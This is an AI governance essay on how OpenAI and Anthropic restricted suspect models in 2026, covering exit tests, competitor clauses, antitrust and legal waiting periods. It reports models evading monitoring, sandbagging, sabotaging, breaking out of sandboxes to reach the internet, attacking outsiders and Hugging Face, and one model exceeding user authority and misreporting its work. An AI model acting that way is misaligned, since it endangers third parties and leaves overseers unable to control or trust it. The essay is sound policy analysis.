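OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met them continued under monitoring. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

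The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI similarly says that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. Neither account mentions a deadline for deciding what to do with the model or a score that the safeguards must reach.

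The start of this restriction is the best-designed part of the four cases. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding trigger because it requires the developer to act while the evidence is still uncertain. Within a day, OpenAI took a limited, reversible step, sorting work by how secure it was.

OpenAI's explanation of the wider slowdown was less consistent. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a post the same day it named the breach as one of two developments behind the slower pace. This matters because an exit test has to address the reason for the restriction. Better security could address the breach, but Astra's hacking ability also called for protection against customers who might misuse it.

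### Why OpenAI released a "Critical" model

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and announced that the company's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after it had first raised the alarm. Because the investigation had confirmed the suspected ability, the argument for release depended entirely on the safeguards.

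The evidence of danger was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file.

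As evidence for its safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face breach. These gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted none. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a task, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

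These are real improvements, but a refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse about one attempt in 12, leaving the filters to block it. OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand and still has not said what rate would be good enough.

The trap result is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not report the number of attempts in its post. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the chance of four clean runs in a row would be 0.44⁴, or about 4%, so Astra almost certainly behaves better than Sol in these traps. Ruling out rarer misbehaviour would take far more runs. OpenAI also designed the traps around a failure it already knew about. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, discussed a later OpenAI halt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem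 appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

One result counted against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It underperformed without being detected when told to, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in its other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour if the monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour.

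An exit test written in August could have specified what would happen if one safeguard improved and another got worse. Without one, OpenAI weighed the results itself. It had promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and it used outside attackers, but none of its posts on the release mentions needing an outsider's agreement. On 18 August, while the restriction was still in place, it also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Nothing in its posts suggests that it loosened the rules to release Astra, but a freeze on amendments would have made it easy to confirm that it hadn't.

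On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The appendix covers a new use of the model, always-on agents called "dots". An always-on agent has more chances to do damage than a chatbot, which is a reason to give each use its own exit test.

### Is the limit on Mythos drift or policy?

Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos models for about eight months, across Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The public gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards. When Anthropic announced the 5.2 models in November, it invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. This limit is separate from the export controls, which ended in June.

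Anthropic's limit on Mythos looks largely like a settled policy. Anthropic already assumes that Mythos could help attackers, so the limit doesn't depend on the result of an investigation. People without access to Mythos have a usable alternative, so a permanent limit would do the public relatively little harm. The limit has also stayed in place through two new versions, whereas restrictions often disappear when a new version is released.

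However, public accounts of the Mythos limit don't name anyone who has accepted the remaining risk or give a date for another review. If Anthropic had set a 90-day expiry date in April, it would have had to decide twice by now whether to keep the limit. The first decision would have been due around July, when Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

That incident exposed the weakness of limiting a model to approved customers. Approval protects against people who would misuse the model, but in this case the model itself caused the trouble, and the institute is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find. Anthropic did respond in other ways. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, including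 one involving Mythos 5. The pause didn't settle who should be using the current model, or with what tools.

The limit on Mythos is therefore best understood as a misuse policy with no review date. It would become drift if Anthropic also relied on it to address doubts about how Mythos behaves when nobody is misusing it.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Early reports of Amodei's essay merged two measures, a pause in releasing models and a pause in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) uses similar language. But the paragraph of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is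 Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining, which Anthropic has not started for the model in question. The pause in release applies to models that already exist or are close to completion.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company met at the time. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

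Amodei says the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". January is therefore the earliest date for a restart, not an expiry date. Training begins if the executives are satisfied, but Amodei's paragraph on the delay does not define the standard that Anthropic must reach, and nobody has to publish a decision in January.

Anthropic paused general release because it found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It has already delayed some launches. The pause could easily have a good exit test, because a developer can measure how many attacks get through a classifier and publish a target. The pause has no end date, but a firm that cannot sell its newest models to the public has plenty of reason to finish improving its classifiers.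 The greater risk is that it will settle for a lower standard than it intended.

Johnson also quotes a less prominent passage where Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. This is the November disclosure that comes closest to a partial restriction on a suspect model. Amodei doesn't name the model there or say what prompted the limit, how long it lasted or who lifted it. Because the restriction affected no customers, outsiders would probably never have heard of it if he hadn't mentioned it.

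The 14-day wait is the only measure with a fixed end. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), says even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study the new model first.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that 14 days may not be long enough to learn much. OpenAI took 26 days to go from "cannot rule out" to confirming that Astra was Critical. A 14-day wait that began on 6 August would have ended on 20 August, 12 days before that confirmation. Anthropic could fix this by adding a term that continues the wait if testers have raised a serious concern that is still unresolved.

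Outsiders also can't easily check what the pretraining delay involves. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a false announcement. According to Johnson, Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. They could give a better answer by comparing the delay with the company's earlier training schedule and publishing whether the delay changed anything.

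### Suspicion and precaution

Anthropic adopted the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait as precautions, without evidence against a particular model, so they can reasonably end on a date or when the company has completed some planned work. The export controls and the limits on Astra restricted models that were under suspicion, and each raised a question that had to be answered before the restriction ended. The pause in general release falls between these two kinds of restriction, because Anthropic had found a fault in its filters but did not claim that any model had misbehaved.

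OpenAI placed further restrictions on suspect models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Late that month, OpenAI also stopped the roll-out of a new model over concerns about whether it stayed within the authority users had given it and accurately reported what it had done. Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, also supported withholding the model, and said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

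A developer with a specific worry still has some reason to describe a restriction as a precaution, because the announcement sounds responsible and nobody will ask later whether the company found the cause. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay is specific enough for embedded evaluators to check, so it is more useful than a general claim to be acting proactively.

### What was missing most often

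None of the measures in the table had a measurable exit test published in advance. The 14-day wait arguably doesn't need one, but the other five do. Only the 14-day wait has an expiry date. No developer had to get an independent reviewer's consent before lifting its own restriction. Commerce had that power over Anthropic in June, but no one outside the department had to approve its decision. Nobody published what further evidence would have moved a restriction to a stricter step.

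The lack of exit tests probably did the most harm. The export controls ended after 19 days and the limits on Astra after 27, so a 30-day deadline would not have affected either. Both restrictions delayed valuable products, so the people involved had strong reasons to end them quickly. Without exit tests, the public cannot judge whether those people resolved the original concern or lowered the standard.

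Deadlines matter more for restrictions that burden the developer little, such as the limit on Mythos or an unannounced limit on internal use. The cases of 2026 are a poor guide to how often such restrictions go unresolved, because journalists report on withdrawn models and delayed launches but rarely hear about a model that staff have used under "temporary" limits for months.

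## Whether a developer would keep its commitment while rivals continue

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up sales or training time in 2026 to restrict their own models, so competition doesn't rule out restraint. But neither had promised in advance to take a stricter step on a fixed day regardless of the consequences. A developer that has made such a promise can still break it, and its rivals will be gaining customers while it decides whether to follow through.

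### When keeping the promise pays

If a firm considers only its own interests, it keeps its promise when

K ≤ q × F + B

Here *K* is how much more it costs the firm to keep the promise than to break it. *F* is the penalty for a breach, including lost trust as well as fines, and *q* is the probability that the firm suffers it. *B* is the harm the firm spares itself by keeping the promise, such as lawsuits from people the model would have injured.

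The invented firm's restriction costs it $1 million a day, and a full suspension would cost $10 million a day. If the firm broke its promise on day 15 by lifting the restriction early, it would save $15 million by day 30. On day 30, with another 15 days of investigation to go, the promise requires it to suspend the model. If it broke the promise then by leaving the old restriction in place, it would save $9 million a day, or $135 million in total. *K* is therefore nine times as large on day 30, when the promise first requires something difficult, as it was on day 15.

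*B* probably shrinks on the same day, because the old restriction was already preventing some of the harm. Suppose the model has a 16% chance of being dangerous and nobody would punish a breach. The firm then gains from suspending the model only if a dangerous model would cost the firm itself more than about $840 million over those 15 days ($135 million / 0.16 ≈ $844 million).

This is another reason to choose a milder default. If the stricter step cost $3 million a day, the firm would save only $30 million by breaking its promise.

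Harm to other people enters *B* only if somebody makes the firm pay for it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse catastrophe costs the firm nothing extra.

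### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. The maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation, which equals about eight minutes of revenue, and $3 million for a later violation, which equals about 23 minutes.

The comparison is slightly exaggerated, because suspending one model would not stop all of Anthropic's sales. If the model brought in a tenth of revenue, suspending it would cost about $18.5 million a day in sales, and the first fine would equal 78 minutes of those sales. The company would also save some computing costs, but the fine is still far too small to change the decision.

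The law may not apply to a developer that misses its own deadline. It will penalise large developers that fail to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A missed deadline would therefore be penalised only if the developer had included it in the framework the law requires, and Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from that framework.

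### Staff, customers and investors

Most of *F* therefore has to come from people who can leave, complain or sell their shares. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

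That is one chief executive's account of his own company. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. Still, many staff at these companies care about the pace of development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the researchers John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They don't ask their own employers to slow down alone, and they acknowledge that each company is under intense pressure not to.

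Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its November delay to pretraining, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a restriction, because it covers only a few hours of trading and a short delay that Anthropic chose itself. They might respond differently to an automatic suspension of its best-selling model. OpenAI's Sam Altman seems to expect public shareholders to make safety work harder. In September he said OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

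These people can react to a broken promise only if they hear about it. For a restriction that affects only internal use, *q* may be close to zero. If the developer announced each restriction and its expiry date on the day it began, outsiders would know when to ask for a decision. This would raise *q* and place almost no burden on the developer.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic gives a different reason for not binding itself, which concerns the world's interests as well as its own. In the introduction to its current policy, it argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

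Karnofsky raised this problem in his 2024 primer and suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. He hoped voluntary commitments would lead to regulation covering all developers, but political support for slowing AI has been much weaker than he hoped.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay puts rough numbers on the argument. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Add an invented figure of 90% if everyone slows down. If *f* is the probability that the others follow Anthropic's example, a pause is worthwhile when

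0.9 × f + 0.6 × (1 − f) > 0.8

which requires *f* to be above two-thirds. A company that doubts its rivals will follow should keep going.

Now suppose a rival believes the same about itself, with Anthropic as the 60% option. It reaches the same conclusion, and both continue, although each thinks a joint slowdown would be better. Critics mainly object that the argument permits every firm to continue, including the least careful one, because each firm judges for itself whether it is the responsible one.

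Mowshowitz adds that a company racing to stay ahead so that it can set a good example also makes its rivals race harder. Amodei accepts this tension, but writes that a company can still raise other companies' standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully. On that view, a careful firm that falls a little behind keeps some of its influence. Other critics argue that AI companies should not treat political will as outside their control, because their chief executives could do a lot to create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

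The argument about lone pauses is reasonable for a halt in all frontier development that might last years, but much weaker for the suspension of one suspect model. A developer that suspends one model for 60 days can keep selling its others, training new ones and doing safety research. If the company relies on the suspended model to speed up its own research, all its other work would slow down. Even then, it could go back to its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse.

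### Anthropic's three competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a developer's commitment depend on what its rivals do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains three such clauses. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Condition | What Anthropic promises | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
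| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed | One competitor can't make the argument, or Anthropic lacks strong evidence that it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay | The safeguard would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor |

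The clauses don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. In that case, the first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and a single weak competitor is enough to keep the second from applying. Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing in situations like this. The first two clauses are probably not in force today, since Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

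Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it lacks information about other companies, because both of its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about them. It admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgement.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other developers' models are already dangerous, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures are useful, but a company can make all of them and still proceed.

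OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, apply by default. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it has since said it will revise, OpenAI may adjust them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If it lacks information about rivals, OpenAI therefore remains bound, whereas Anthropic would not. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and a single careless competitor could give every company with a similar clause a reason to loosen its rules.

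### When conditional promises hold

Suppose two firms each promise to restrict a certain kind of model as long as the other does. They keep that promise whether both firms restrict their models or neither does. The promise supports joint restraint only if both firms start out restricting their models and each can see that the other is doing so.

With more firms, this gets difficult quickly. If four developers each have to verify the other three, they need 12 successful checks. Suppose that any failed check releases the firm that made it, which in turn releases the others. If each check has a 90% chance of confirming that a restrained rival really is restrained, and the checks are independent, the arrangement survives one round with probability

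0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If a commitment has a 99% chance of surviving each check, it has about an 89% chance of surviving all of them. Clauses that require strong evidence of rivals' good behaviour can therefore fail even if nobody cheats.

Better verification is one remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. An organisation working inside several companies could confirm, without passing on their secrets, that each was keeping its restrictions.

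The other remedy is to reverse the default, so that a restriction stands unless the developer has strong evidence that a rival is not holding back. Failure to verify a rival's compliance would then not release any developer from its commitment. A rival that cheated in secret would gain an advantage, but only a limited one over a 90-day restriction.

The risk the developer suspects also matters. Restricting a model to prevent criminal misuse may protect few people if criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model without safeguards. But if the developer suspects that the model will sabotage its research or break into other companies' systems, a rival's recklessness doesn't make the model any safer to run. A competitor clause in a commitment about suspect models should therefore cover only misuse. It should also require the outside reviewer to confirm the evidence about the rival,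 and loosen the restriction by only one step.

### What a delay costs and what it achieves

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of that gap. But Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5–7% of the 42-day delay.

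Amodei's figure describes Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland's is an estimate of the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, which also means that Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Even a delay that postpones little can be worthwhile if the company uses the time to set up protections for a model's weights before the model exists.

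A waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one has a larger effect, because it applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock estimated this effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
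|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait for each new model | With 60–90 days, the same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | With 60 days, superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

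The two sets of figures largely agree, but they come from the same family of models, so neither confirms the other. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. They are also based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the wait has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

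Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. If six more generations of Claude follow the start of runaway self-improvement, which Häggström considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

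These estimates are mildly encouraging about quarantining a suspect model. If a company can keep its newest model out of research for two weeks and lose little progress, it can probably quarantine a suspect model during an investigation without losing much either. The same fact limits what quarantine achieves, because the company will keep building the next model in the meantime.

### The statements of 12 September

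The leaders of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m.

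Amodei explained the change by saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators.

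The statements don't define "slow", and a company gives up very little by agreeing with an essay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence the election. Both companies have since accepted real delays. OpenAI stopped the roll-out of a new model later in September, and Anthropic announced its own measures in November. But each company chose its own measures and can end them when it likes, so these delays don't show that either would keep a promise to tighten a restriction automatically.

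The administration preferred voluntary action. On 29 September, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Amodei, the accord recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such steps could help companies verify one another's restrictions, but they leave *F* roughly unchanged.

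### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

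Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop the agreement. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as acceptance. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

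The companies have struggled to get an antitrust exemption. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Congress had not enacted it when the consumers sued. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

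These critics have a point, since an agreement between the four leading companies to release fewer improvements would also protect them from each other's competition. But the companies may not need a broad exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a debate in November over whether existing law can already separate genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion.

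There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, notes in a comment that the US antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on the subject. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on whether to write new ones. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaborations.

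A developer that restricts its own suspect model on its own evidence faces less legal risk, because Section 1 applies to agreements and not to decisions a company makes alone. Competitor clauses are riskier. If two companies each publish a promise to hold back as long as the other does, a plaintiff could describe the promises as an offer and an acceptance, much as the consumers have done with the September statements. A clause would probably be easier to defend if it referred to an outside reviewer's findings about safeguards and left out release dates and the pace of improvement. The threat of triple damages still discourages the joint restraint that would make each firm's promise easier to keep.

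### Waiting periods set by law

A statute avoids much of this problem because the companies don't have to agree with one another. If every US developer faces the same rule, a restricted firm loses fewer customers to domestic rivals, so *K* falls. Legislators can also make *F* large enough to deter breaches. The invented firm saves $9 million a day by refusing to suspend its model, so if a regulator would catch and punish half of such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $18 million a day.

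Amodei proposes a 60- to 90-day wait, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He prefers such a cap to Amodei's other proposal, to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international agreement.

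Foreign competitors limit how far a domestic law can go. In September, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gould and Bostock's estimate of a 126-day delay fits within that lead, though only narrowly at the lower end. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

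A law on suspect models would need much less time. Legislators could achieve most of its purpose by making the agency's power to lengthen the wait automatic. A new model with an unresolved safety concern on day 60 would then stay out of capabilities research until the developer passed an exit test. Only companies with a suspect model would face the delay, and a domestic rival that found similar evidence about its own model would face the same rule.
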